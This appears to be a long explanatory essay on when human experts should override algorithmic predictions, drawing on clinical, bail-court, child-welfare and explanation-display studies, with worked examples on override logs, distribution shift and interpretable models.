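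The formula is equivalent to requiring that more than half of all overrides be right. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) proves a related result. If a model is more accurate than unaided experts, and the experts never reject an answer they had also reached themselves, the combination is more accurate than either alone exactly when the experts' overrides are right more often than wrong.

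They also analysed seven clinical studies in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and then gave a final diagnosis. Their counts show that catching many errors helps little if clinicians also reject too many right answers. Radiologists reading knee scans caught 66% of the errors of a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time, but they also overturned 20% of its right answers, so they corrected 203 errors and introduced 249. Endoscopists judging bowel lesions on video used a real AI tool that was right 73% of the time. They caught only 42% of its errors but overturned just 5.5% of its right answers, so they corrected 1,199 errors and introduced 424.

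The final diagnoses were more accurate than both the AI and the unaided clinicians in three of the seven studies. In the other four, the main problem seems to have been false overrides, where clinicians rejected correct AI answers. In three of those four, they overturned at least 16% of the AI's right answers, compared with no more than about 11% in any of the successes. Campagner and colleagues instead attribute the four failures to a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. But by their own counts, clinicians overrode the AI about equally often in the failures (16–29% of its answers) and the successes (15–28%). Five of the seven studies used a simulated AI, whose mistakes may have been easier or harder to spot than a real model's.

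*Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023) explains why experts who are less accurate than a model may still be worth consulting. If they see something missing from the data, their predictions can contain information that no algorithm trained on those data could capture, even if they make poor use of everything else. A doctor who is right 70% of the time alone could improve an 85% accurate model by overriding it in ten cases out of a thousand and being right in eight of them, although replacing all the model's answers with the doctor's would lower accuracy to 70%.

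### Unequal costs

When one kind of error is worse than the other, the hospital has to assess overrides separately in each direction. It measures a, d and f among the patients whom the model would treat, and again among those whom it would not. In each group, overriding helps when

d(1 − a) × harm avoided per corrected error > f·a × harm done per false override

A doctor who treats patients against the model's advice risks 1 unit of harm to prevent 9, so this kind of override reduces harm overall if more than 10% of those patients have sepsis. A doctor who withholds treatment that the model recommends risks 9 units to prevent 1, so more than 90% of those patients must not have sepsis. The 10% figure is the decision threshold for a single case and 90% is its complement, so the rule for a policy agrees with the rule for one case.

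Without the 90% requirement, a doctor could withhold treatment at random from patients with a 12% risk and be right 88% of the time, yet still do harm on average. A trader can skip the percentages and add up the money each override gained or lost.

### Checking the model's number

Both rules assume the model's probability is sound. Sometimes an expert has good reason to doubt it, even without private information about the case.

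The simplest reason to override a model is a wrong or missing input. Someone may have typed a blood pressure of 30 instead of 130, or the laboratory may not have returned a result. The doctor can check the values and their times against the chart and the patient. Software often fills gaps with older values, so a score that looks current may depend on yesterday's blood test. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) tested a model of hospital deaths that filled gaps this way, using records from seven Toronto hospitals. A trading model can similarly treat a two-for-one share split, which halves the price, as a crash. The best remedy is to correct the input and run the model again, since the new output may need no override.

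A second reason for doubt is distribution shift, a difference between the cases a model was trained on and the cases it is now used for. A doctor can compare a patient's age, illness and type of hospital with the developer's description of the training data. A trader can ask whether the training data included a market with similar volatility or interest rates. Hospitals that adopted one widely used sepsis model found that a good record elsewhere is not enough.

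Subasri and colleagues tested a way to detect shifts across many patients without waiting for outcomes. Their software runs the model on earlier and recent patients, then applies a statistical test to see whether the two sets of scores plausibly come from the same population. Repeating the test over a moving 14-day window shows when a change began. The method works on an opaque model because it uses only the model's scores.

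The test flagged younger patients and those admitted from nursing homes. It also showed that models carried over from teaching hospitals to community hospitals, but not the other way round. Some results would have been hard to guess. Upgrading a blood test for heart damage at two hospitals caused no detectable shift, but changes in how often another hospital ordered two other blood tests did cause one. After those changes, the model became markedly worse at ranking patients with respiratory disease by their risk of death. The test found no shift for the COVID-19 pandemic as a whole, but the moving window detected one in April 2020, during the first wave.

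A doctor can't use this method to find out whether the model is wrong about a particular patient. The method can also miss a serious problem. For example, if a new treatment halves the death rate among patients whose recorded data look the same as before, the model's scores will stay the same when they should have halved.

A third source of trouble is a change in instruments, which people may not notice. Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues (2026), in *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings*, report that a breast-screening AI began recalling several times as many women after an upgrade to the image-processing software that hardly changed how the images looked. Their audit of 498 British mammography systems found seven models of machine, each running between two and seven versions of the workstation software. Each image file's header records the software version and many of the processing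 settings, so a hospital can set up automatic alerts for changes to them. New analysers and batches of reagents can also shift a laboratory's results, and *Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine* recommends checking whether the data reaching the model have changed.

Calibration can also drift, and one doctor doesn't see enough patients to check it against outcomes. If a perfectly calibrated model gives 20 patients a 10% risk of sepsis each, there is a 12% chance that none of them develops it, so such a run doesn't prove the model is faulty. Among 100 such patients, there is less than a 1% chance of three or fewer cases, so a result that low is a good reason to investigate.

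In cancer screening, outcomes may take years to arrive. In the meantime, *TRIAGE* recommends monitoring changes in the inputs and the spread of scores separately for different groups of patients, because stable overall figures can hide drift within one group. Some hospitals' tools use a control chart called CUSUM, one of the methods reviewed in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*. It keeps a running total of departures from the expected level, so many small departures in the same direction eventually set off an alarm.

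A trial of Google's mammography AI shows why it matters which part of a model has failed. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, ran it at two London screening services in 2023 without letting it affect care. They had chosen its cut-off for recalling women using data from 2016. At one service it would have recalled 11.3% of women, while the first human reader recalled 3.8%. The AI still ranked women by risk as well as before, so the researchers only needed to raise the cut-off, which they did after about two weeks. The AI's recall rate at that service fell to 6.7%, against 4.7% for the human reader. At the other service, it fell only from 12.3% to 10%. Readers who overrode the AI's recalls one by one would have treated a faulty setting as hundreds of separate disagreements. Kelly and colleagues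 also found that the mix of women varied so much from week to week that drift was hard to detect.

### What out-of-distribution detectors miss

Some systems come with an out-of-distribution detector, which is meant to warn users when a case is unlike the training data. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that the common kinds instead measure either how far the model's features (its internal summary of a case) lie from those of the training cases, or how unsure the model is about which label to choose.

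Both can fail on an input that any person would recognize as strange. A model that has learned only to tell cats from dogs may classify an aeroplane as a dog with high confidence if the aeroplane has the features that separate dogs from cats. In one experiment, Li and colleagues trained a network on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. A standard feature-based detector scored 0.537 at telling the dogs from familiar images, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The network's training had not required it to learn what distinguishes a dog from a cat. Larger models and more training data did not remove the underlying problem.

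Detectors based on uncertainty also raise alarms over familiar cases that are hard to classify. Such a detector may flag a patient on the borderline between two common diagnoses and miss one whose disease was absent from the training data. These experiments show why a doctor who recognizes an unusual illness shouldn't be reassured by the absence of a warning, though they used photographs and so don't show how often a particular hospital's detector fails.

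### Pausing or seeking more data

A patient unlike the training data may also be unlike anyone the doctor has treated, so doubt about the model doesn't make the doctor right. If the score is unusable, the doctor should start from the hospital's usual rate for similar patients and apply the likelihood ratios to that. The doctor then has to count in full any evidence that the score would have reflected, such as low blood pressure.

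It is often better to gather more information before deciding. A perfect test can prevent no more harm than the better of the two current choices would be expected to cause. For sepsis, this limit is 0.9 units at a risk of 10%, where treating and waiting are equally bad, but only 0.36 units at 4% and 0.09 at 1%. Tests are therefore most valuable near the threshold, or when plausible likelihood ratios fall on both sides of the break-even value. For the confused patient, for example, a ratio of 2 favors waiting and a ratio of 5 favors treating. If delay is dangerous, the doctor can start antibiotics while the test is running and stop them if it comes back negative. Similarly, a trader can place a smaller order, and a chemist can run a cheap stability test before paying for a difficult synthesis.

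When a fault affects a whole class of patients, the hospital should address the problem in the model instead of leaving each doctor to override it. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics* recommends reviewing, recalibrating, retraining, restricting or withdrawing the model, depending on the risk. *Automated Interpretation of Lung Sounds by Deep Learning in Children With Asthma* reports that a widely used sepsis alert had to be switched off during the COVID-19 pandemic because it could not adapt to the changing mix of patients.

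Someone needs the authority to make that decision. *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, an interview study, found that responsibility for monitoring was often unclear, and *Digital infrastructures and data interoperability in radiology for prevention* calls for a named owner and "stop rules" agreed in advance. For instance, a hospital might suspend a sepsis model if its alerts doubled for a week with no matching rise in confirmed cases. A sudden increase in overrides should also prompt a check of the inputs and instruments, because doctors may notice a fault before the monitoring software detects it.

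## Measuring whether experts override well

Meehl wanted someone to count how often clinicians are right when they call a case exceptional. This is hard because a patient's ordinary record leaves out some of the necessary facts, and an override can itself prevent anyone from seeing the outcome that would show whether the clinician or the model was right.

### The override log

A hospital's log needs five entries for each case.

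| Entry | Example | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Model's output | 4% risk of sepsis, with the model's version and inputs | Telling a bad prediction from a bad input |
| Doctor's prior judgement | 15%, written down before the score appeared | Showing whether the score changed the doctor's mind |
| Reason | Confused since breakfast, according to his daughter | Checking each kind of cue separately |
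| Action | Antibiotics started at 10:40 | Showing who prevailed |
| Outcome | Sepsis confirmed or ruled out by fixed criteria | Showing who was right |

The prior judgement is the entry people will most want to skip. Suppose a doctor means to treat a patient, sees a low score and decides to wait, and the patient then develops sepsis. This mistake would not appear in a list of overrides, because the doctor followed the score. Recording a prior judgement for every patient would take too long, but recording it for a random sample is enough to estimate how often this happens.

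The log must also include the cases where the doctor followed the model. Without them, the hospital can't calculate what share of the model's errors doctors catch or what share of its correct answers they overturn. AuntMinnieEurope's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* advises trainees to write one line whenever they overrule the model or its answer replaces theirs, so that after a year they know where the tool fails in their own department. This takes little effort and helps find faults, but it doesn't provide enough data to calculate either rate.

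Dates matter because people use a model differently as they get used to it. They may check it less or start ignoring its alerts. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, found that only 51 of 274 randomized trials of algorithmic assistance addressed this. They also point out that a hospital can log the model's recommendation even for patients whose doctors don't see it.

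Outcomes are hard to interpret when treatment can change them. If a doctor gives antibiotics against the model's advice and the patient stays well, either the antibiotics worked or the patient never needed them. A diagnosis is easier to score, because later treatment doesn't change whether the disease was present at the time. The log should therefore use evidence collected before treatment where possible, such as an initial blood sample.

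### Outcomes that nobody sees

Some of the best evidence on overriding comes from American bail courts, where a judge decides whether an arrested person goes home to await trial. Many courts give the judge a risk score and a recommendation. The judge wants to avoid misconduct, which means failing to appear in court or being arrested again. Only released defendants can commit misconduct, so nobody learns what a detained defendant would have done. Researchers call this problem selective labels because the data include outcomes for only some decisions.

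Suppose a judge released 80 of 100 defendants, and 12 of those released (15%) committed misconduct. A risk tool would also have released 80, including 70 of the same people and 10 whom the judge detained. Ten of the 70 committed misconduct. The tool's misconduct rate would therefore be 12.5% if none of the 10 detained defendants would have committed misconduct, and 25% if all of them would have. Because the records don't include what those 10 would have done if released, we can't tell from them whether the judge did better or worse than the tool.

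Scoring the tool only on people the judge released will make it look more accurate than it is if the judge detained the defendants who were more dangerous than their scores suggested.

Raw misconduct rates also don't separate skill from strictness. A judge who overrides the tool simply to detain more people may see less misconduct without being any better at telling who is dangerous, so a fair comparison holds the release rate fixed.

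### Ninety per cent of judges

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, got around both problems in a study of 37,855 cases that 62 judges handled in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges worked in shifts, so defendants were assigned to them almost at random once the researchers accounted for the time of the shift. Each judge therefore saw a similar mix of defendants, and differences between their results came from the judges.

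The method has four steps:

1. Take all defendants at or below some risk score. For each judge, plot the share released against the misconduct rate among those released.
2. Draw a line through the judges and extend it to a release rate of 100%. A judge who released everyone would have no hidden outcomes, so the end of the line estimates the misconduct rate of the whole group.
3. Repeat this for other cut-off scores. The results show how much misconduct the tool would have produced at each release rate.
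4. Compare each judge with the tool at that judge's own release rate, and correct for chance variation.

Judges overrode 12% of the tool's recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain. At the judges' existing release rates, their overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the tool and 10% did better. About 69% did worse than they would have by randomly choosing whom to release.

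The averages make the random comparison plausible. Judges released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those committed misconduct. If everybody had been released, an estimated 14.7% would have done so, which means the people the judges detained seem to have been no more dangerous than the people they let go. The evidence for the random comparison is weaker than for the main result. The 69% has a standard error of 14 points, so the true share could be anywhere from about 41% to 97%. The 90% is more precise, with a range of roughly 78% or more, though that range also allows for hardly any judges beating the tool.

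Differences between judges persist over time, which would not happen if they were just luck. Angelova and colleagues split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half. A judge who did one point worse than the tool in the first half did about 0.7 points worse in the second.

91% of judges still did worse than the tool when the researchers weighted offences by their cost to society, to allow for the possibility that judges had goals other than low misconduct. More accurate judges also tended to treat white and non-white defendants with the same risk more equally, so a trade-off between accuracy and racial fairness doesn't explain the result either.

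### What the better judges did

To see what set the better judges apart, Angelova and colleagues split the 62 into a stronger and a weaker group by how likely each judge was to do worse than the tool. On average, the stronger group's misconduct rate was 1.5 percentage points below the tool's, and the weaker group's was 3.5 points above it. Sorting judges by their results probably exaggerates the gap somewhat.

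The stronger judges overrode the tool about as often as the weaker ones for defendants with similar observable characteristics and scores. Experience, sex, race, party and a law degree didn't predict which judges were stronger. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be among the stronger judges, which was the only significant difference in background.

The stronger and weaker judges differed in how they used private information. The researchers trained a model to imitate each group's decisions from the facts that the risk tool used, and the two models performed almost identically. The stronger judges did better than their model, so whatever else they considered helped them, while the weaker judges did worse than theirs.

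Weaker judges were more likely to detain people who had no telephone number or an out-of-state address, though neither predicted risk well. They gave too little weight to warnings from court staff that did predict misconduct. Unrelated cases also affected their decisions. After a hearing for someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, weaker judges' release rate for other defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while stronger judges' rate hardly changed. In a survey of 28 of the judges, the stronger ones put more weight on mental health, drug use and money, and less on race.

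Most of this private information was in a report that the judges read before a hearing of under five minutes. It was private only in that the tool did not use it, so the tool's developers could have tested much of it as an input.

The tool was also not opaque. It added up points for facts such as age and earlier convictions, and the judges had learned how it worked. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, report that most risk tools in criminal justice are of this older kind, and that there is little evidence on when judges' overrides help. Angelova and colleagues also compared the judges with an opaque model that combined many decision trees. The model cut misconduct by a further 0.4 points, and 95% of judges did worse than it. But the judges never saw its output, so the study doesn't show whether their overrides of it would have been better or worse.

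### The child-welfare workers who caught a fault

Staff at a hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did much better. They take calls about possible child abuse or neglect and decide which ones to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a risk score from 1 to 20 based on public records. Workers saw the score without its inputs or any explanation, so it was effectively opaque. The highest-risk calls carried a "mandatory" label, and workers needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate them.

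The county later found that a technical fault had fed wrong values into the model, often zeros where there should have been a history. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones the workers had seen. Most of the scores the workers saw were right or nearly right. The wrong ones created an accidental experiment in how workers respond to bad scores, which an ethics board would not have allowed the county to run deliberately.

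Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher, and about 30% of the rest. Social workers then opened a case for more than half of the families they visited whose displayed score was too low, compared with 15% of the others. Workers investigated calls that should have carried the mandatory label at about the same rate, however low the displayed score was.

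Workers were worse at catching scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all calls labelled mandatory, and still investigated 57% of those labelled mandatory by mistake.

The workers could do this because they had the call itself and could look up the correct records. A doctor who can see that the chart doesn't match the patient is in much the same position. The workers had also learned the job before the score existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether people trained with it would do as well.

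This study is compatible with the one on bail, because it measures whether workers noticed a broken score, while the judges were mostly overriding a score that worked. It doesn't prove that the workers' overrides were better for children than following a correct score would have been. Selective labels are a problem here too, because a family that nobody visited has no recorded result.

### How far these records transfer

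Two commercial studies found results similar to those from the bail courts. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) found, according to Angelova and colleagues, that hiring managers who often overrode recommendations ended up with worse hires. The study compared managers with one another, so it doesn't show which overrides were mistakes. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) ran a field experiment at a car-parts retailer whose merchants could override a data-driven tool. The overrides lowered profits overall but helped with products whose sales were still growing, where past data are presumably a poorer guide.

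Evidence from courts, hotlines and shops is relevant to doctors because people in those settings make thousands of similar decisions that can be compared with a fixed recommendation, and cases are sometimes assigned by chance. Medicine has some comparable evidence. Angelova and colleagues cite work by Abaluck and others that found no measurable justification for most departures from treatment guidelines for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat.

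The 90% figure shouldn't be applied to hospitals, because a bail judge works from a short report and has one legal aim, while a doctor can examine the patient and has to weigh several aims. As with judges, doctors who have the same training and override equally often probably differ in how well they do it. The method also works in hospitals where a rota decides which doctor a patient gets, but it fails if senior doctors take the sickest patients.

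A trader needs it less, because the market usually shows what a refused trade would have earned. A chemist faces the same problem as a judge, since a compound that nobody makes has no result. The company can fix that by making a few of the rejected compounds, chosen at random.

### Testing for information the model lacks

A hospital may want to know whether its doctors have any useful private information before it asks whether they use it well. *Auditing for Human Expertise* gives a test that needs only past records:

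1. Find pairs of patients whose recorded inputs are identical, or as close as possible.
2. For each pair, toss a coin. On heads, swap the doctors' two decisions.
3. Count the errors in the new, partly swapped data.
4. Repeat this many times, say 1,000.
5. See how often the swapped data have as few errors as the real data. If they almost never do, the doctors knew something that wasn't in the inputs.

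Pairs of patients with the same inputs can show whether a doctor has information beyond those inputs. Suppose the doctor admits Ann and sends Bob home, and only Ann turns out to have needed the hospital. The doctor made no errors, and swapping the decisions would have produced two. A doctor with no private information would match the decisions to the right patients half the time, so one pair is weak evidence. The chance of getting five such pairs right by luck is 1 in 32. Pairs in which both patients received the same decision or had the same outcome don't affect the count.

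The paper that introduced the test applied it to 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the gut. Doctors can assess such patients with the Glasgow-Blatchford score, a readable formula with nine inputs. Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical inputs, 44 could distinguish the two possibilities, and the doctors ordered 42 of those correctly. The probability of doing that well by chance is below one in a billion. But the first 100 pairs included only six such pairs, and the doctors ordered five correctly, which could easily be chance. A small department may therefore have too few patients for a clear result.

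These doctors admitted 86% of patients, when about 42% needed it, and were right 55% of the time. A rule of admitting everyone who scored above 1 would have been right 60% of the time and missed hardly any more of the patients who needed care. But the doctors knew things that the score left out, perhaps including who was taking blood thinners.

When an opaque model uses hundreds of inputs, no two patients will match on all of them, but the hospital can pair patients who have the same score. The test then shows whether doctors add anything to that model, although what they add may come from recorded facts that the model handles badly. The test assumes that the decision doesn't affect the outcome, so it suits diagnosis better than treatment. *Discretion in the Loop* adapts the test to actions, specifically the help college advisers gave students, and its version can be used even where nobody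 saved the risk scores.

Passing the test means only that useful information exists. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024) show in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* how to find the cases where it is worth using. They sort patients into groups within which no model of a chosen type can tell who has the disease. They then check whether the expert's opinion still predicts the outcome inside each group.

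Suppose 100 chest X-rays look alike to the model, which gives each a 30% risk of a collapsed lung. A radiologist picks out 40 of them, and 20 of those patients have the condition, compared with 10 of the other 60. The right estimates are then 50% for the first set and 17% for the second. The Brier score falls from 0.21 to about 0.183. Alur and colleagues prove that the improvement is at least

4 × (covariance of opinion and outcome)²

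apart from a small error in forming the groups. The covariance here is 0.20 − 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.08, which guarantees an improvement of 0.0256, and the actual one is 0.0267. If the radiologist's picks had been no better than chance, the covariance would have been zero and the procedure would have ignored them.

On real chest X-rays, the experts were no better than the models on average. But the experts' opinions helped in groups that made up nearly 30% of patients, and the researchers could identify those groups in advance.

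### Why experts may never find out

Experts left to learn from experience may never discover how good a model is. In *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, de Véricourt and Gurkan (2023) consider a doctor who uses a machine's advice to decide whether to do a biopsy. The biopsy result shows whether the machine was right, but a doctor who overrules the machine and skips the biopsy has no result to learn from.

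*Machines can make better decisions than humans, but how do we know* (2023) presents a mathematical model in which a doctor can keep regularly overruling the machine forever, without ever ignoring it completely. The doctor can also come to believe wrongly that the machine is better. The paper explains that constant overriding need not come from dislike of machines, because the way the work is set up can prevent doctors from learning. The hospital can break the pattern by following up a random sample of the patients whose biopsies its doctors skipped.

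The second obstacle is blame. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, suppose that a mistake is worse for the decision-maker if it went against a recommendation. A doctor may fear an audit, or just feel worse about the mistake. The added penalty changes the threshold the doctor uses.

The sepsis threshold was 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. If the model recommends waiting and the doctor expects 1 extra unit of blame for treating needlessly, the doctor's threshold becomes (1 + 1)/(1 + 1 + 9), or 18%, so the confused patient, whose risk was about 17%, goes untreated. If the model recommends treatment and a miss would bring 9 extra units of blame, the threshold drops to 1/(1 + 9 + 9), or about 5%. The doctor then treats a patient whose risk is really 7%, although waiting would do less harm.

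There is some evidence that recommendations affect judges' decisions apart from the predictions behind them. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared bail cases in which judges did and did not receive a recommendation. Lenient recommendations made lenient decisions 30–40% more common in borderline cases. McKay (2025) notes in *Who decides?* that this happened even when the predictions stayed the same. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote. The judges returned to their usual behavior soon afterwards, and defendants' misconduct barely changed.

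Blame also distorts the log. If doctors expect to be blamed for wrong overrides, they will override only when they are nearly certain. The share of overrides that prove right will rise, and the hospital may take this as a good sign while patients like the confused man go untreated. The prior judgements would reveal the problem, because they show how often doctors disagreed with the model but did not override it.

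### What the record should change

The log can rarely settle which doctors should be allowed to override. Individual records matter in principle, because in the bail study some people's overrides helped and others' did harm, and seniority was a poor guide to which. But even with about 600 cases per judge, Angelova and colleagues could rarely be sure about any one judge. A doctor who was right in 12 of 20 overrides could have a true rate anywhere from 36% to 81%. If a doctor has a poor record over several years, the hospital should ask for a second opinion on their overrides rather than ban them, since even that doctor will sometimes know a decisive fact that the model lacks. Everyone else should at least get their own results back. Tracking overrides has a precedent in banking, where supervisors expect lenders to do it.

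A hospital can judge a reason for overriding the model sooner than it can judge an individual doctor, because it can pool cases across doctors. Suppose doctors treated 200 patients against the model's advice because of new confusion, and 30 of them had sepsis. That is 15%, above the 10% at which such overrides are worthwhile. If they treated another 200 because the patient "looked unwell" and only 8 had sepsis, the rate is 4%, and the hospital should stop accepting that reason as sufficient on its own. It has to judge decisions to withhold treatment separately, by the stricter 90% test.

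If a reason for overriding the model keeps proving right, it should be added to the model. The hospital should make confusion a standard field in the record, and the developers should retrain the model once there are enough cases. After that, doctors have to stop adjusting for confusion themselves, or they will count it twice. If the log shows doctors repeatedly correcting the same wrong input, as in Allegheny County, the hospital needs to repair the data feed at once, and retraining can wait.

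The retraining data also need checking. If doctors gave confused patients early antibiotics and most of those patients recovered, a careless developer could produce a model that treats confusion as a good sign. The count of overrides must restart with each new version of the model.

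## What the expert should see before deciding

A hospital that has measured how well its doctors override a model may be able to improve their overrides by changing what the screen shows. It can use its log to check how often doctors catch the model's errors and how often they overturn its right answers. A new display works if it improves one of these rates without a larger loss on the other. A display that only makes every output more convincing lowers both rates. If the model is usually right, average accuracy then rises, and the hospital may not notice that its doctors now miss more of the model's mistakes.

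### How post-hoc explanations work

The screen often includes a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after an opaque model has given its output. One kind, feature attribution, divides the output among the inputs. Suppose a sepsis model gives a risk of 5% when typical values stand in for both blood pressure and breathing rate, 9% with the patient's real blood pressure, 7% with the real breathing rate and 15% with both. Blood pressure adds 4 percentage points if its real value is entered first and 8 if it is entered second, so its share is the average, 6 points. The same method gives breathing rate 4 points, and the two shares add up to the 10-point rise. SHAP, a widely used technique, does this for every input, using shortcuts because the number of possible orders quickly becomes too large to try them all.

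For images, the usual explanation is a heat map. A network that reads X-rays contains grids recording where in the picture it has detected particular patterns. Grad-CAM weights each grid by how much the score for the diagnosis would rise if that pattern were stronger, adds the grids together and overlays the result on the X-ray in colour. Similar methods colour the atoms of a molecule for a chemist.

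Explanation methods such as feature attributions and heat maps describe the model's calculation, so even an accurate explanation can accompany a wrong output. If someone typed a blood pressure of 30 instead of 130, the attribution will list low blood pressure as the main reason for the alarm, which is a reason a doctor would expect. A heat map shows which parts of an image influenced the model, but not how the model interpreted them. A red patch over the lower lung looks the same whether the model recognized pneumonia there or mistook fluid from heart failure for pneumonia.

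### The JAMA trial of heat maps

In a 2023 JAMA study, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested heat maps on 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused real patients' breathing to fail. The study assigned each clinician two cases without a model, three with a sound model and three with a model the researchers had deliberately biased. About half the clinicians also saw heat maps. Without a model, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows the change from that figure in percentage points.

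| Model | Output alone | Output with heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heat maps recovered about 2 of the 11 points lost to the biased models. The true effect could be anywhere from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2 points, so the maps may have helped somewhat but probably did not undo the damage.

One of the biased models predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. Malcom and Smith, in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, report that the heat maps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density, which is common at that age. A clinician had to notice that the colours lay over bone, work out that the model was using bone density as a proxy for age, and conclude that the output was worthless. A line of text saying "main reason: patient is over 80" might have worked better, but the trial didn't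 test one.

### Whether written reasons do better

Language models can produce explanations in ordinary sentences, which are easier to read than a heat map. But these explanations may not match the calculation that produced the answer. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025) calls a match between the two faithfulness and treats it as essential in medicine.

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports the most encouraging trial. The researchers randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases unaided, with a diagnosis alone from GPT-4, with its five most likely diagnoses, or with a diagnosis and step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the reasoning scored 12.2 percentage points higher than the unaided group and 7.2 points higher than those who saw the diagnosis alone.

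Part of that advantage came from better advice, because GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it didn't. The reasoning still had an advantage after adjustment for this, but there was no significant effect in a comparison limited to cases where GPT-4 did equally well in every format. Spitzer and colleagues think the reasoning helped radiologists spot errors, but their figures support this only when the reasoning is compared with the list of five. When the diagnosis and the explanation were both wrong, radiologists followed GPT-4 30.4% of the time with the reasoning, 30.6% with the diagnosis alone and 80.0% with the list. The reasoning did make them more likely to accept correct diagnoses.

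Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, compared a diagnosis and confidence level alone with three kinds of explanation: heat maps, similar images and written reasons. A language model wrote the reasons to support a diagnosis made by another model, so when that other model misclassified a harmless mole as melanoma, the text described the mole's asymmetry.

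Among 623 laypeople judging moles, when the model's output was right, seeing it raised accuracy by 13.4 points with written reasons and 8.6 without. When the output was wrong, accuracy fell by 21.1 points with reasons and 14.6 without. Adding reasons gave better results overall because the model was right on 10 of every 12 images. On these figures, it would give worse results than the output alone if the model's accuracy fell below about 58%.

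The 153 primary care doctors in the study had a harder task, naming the disease, and wrong outputs hardly changed their accuracy under any display. Without help, their first choice was right only 11.5% of the time, so wrong outputs had few correct answers to change, though Xu and colleagues call the result resilience. Written reasons helped these doctors least, adding about 18 points compared with 26 for the output alone, but that difference could be chance.

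Citations let a doctor check a model's answer. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) describe CORA, a system they built to search guidelines, textbooks and case reports and link its answers to them. Forty-six dermatology physicians answered questions, saw CORA's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could then change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

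The citations helped show when CORA was right. Its answers were correct 92.9% of the time when most of the physicians reading a question found that the citations supported them, and 65.8% when they didn't. But the citations also made its mistakes harder to reject. When a physician was right and CORA was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases where the citations didn't seem to support CORA, but in only 8 of 23 where they did. These numbers are small, and a physician who already found an answer convincing may have read its sources more generously. The study also had no group that saw CORA's answers without citations, so the citations may not have contributed to the gain in accuracy.

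Jabbour's central result has held up in these trials. Explanations sometimes help experts accept correct outputs, but none of the trials shows that experts reject more wrong outputs with an explanation than with the output alone. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, offers a plausible hypothesis about why. A doctor can check a flagged spot on a mammogram by looking at it, but checking a fluent diagnosis takes nearly as much work as making one.

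### Interpretable models or tested accuracy

Rudin, who wants only interpretable models in high-stakes work, argues that post-hoc explanations can't be fully faithful, because an explanation that matched the opaque model in every case could replace it. An explanation that matches in 90% of cases misdescribes the other 10%, and the user can't tell which those are. She also disputes that interpretable models are usually less accurate, at least where the inputs are meaningful measurements. Her example from criminal justice is a three-condition rule based on age, sex and previous offences that predicts rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary risk score used by American courts.

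An interpretable model also suits someone who has to decide whether to override it. A doctor who can read the whole formula knows whether it already includes the patient's confusion, and so whether adjusting for confusion would count the same evidence twice. Showing people how an algorithm uses its features reduced their errors in combining its advice with private information, according to a study by Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2025) described in *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making* (Guo and Spiess, 2026).

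*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) makes the best-known case for readable models. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. A neural network did best. Given one patient who died and one who survived, it ranked the first as riskier 86% of the time, compared with 77% for logistic regression, a simple weighted formula. But another model, trained on the same records to produce readable rules, included a rule that asthma lowers the risk of death.

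In the records, pneumonia patients with asthma were more likely to survive than other patients because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that relied on this pattern to send them home would have removed the treatment that kept them alive. The researchers feared that the neural network had also learned the pattern, along with other errors nobody could see, so they chose logistic regression. Caruana's team later built a model that adds up a separate curve for each input, plus terms for some pairs of inputs. It was about as accurate as the opaque methods they compared it with, and doctors could see the asthma effect and remove it.

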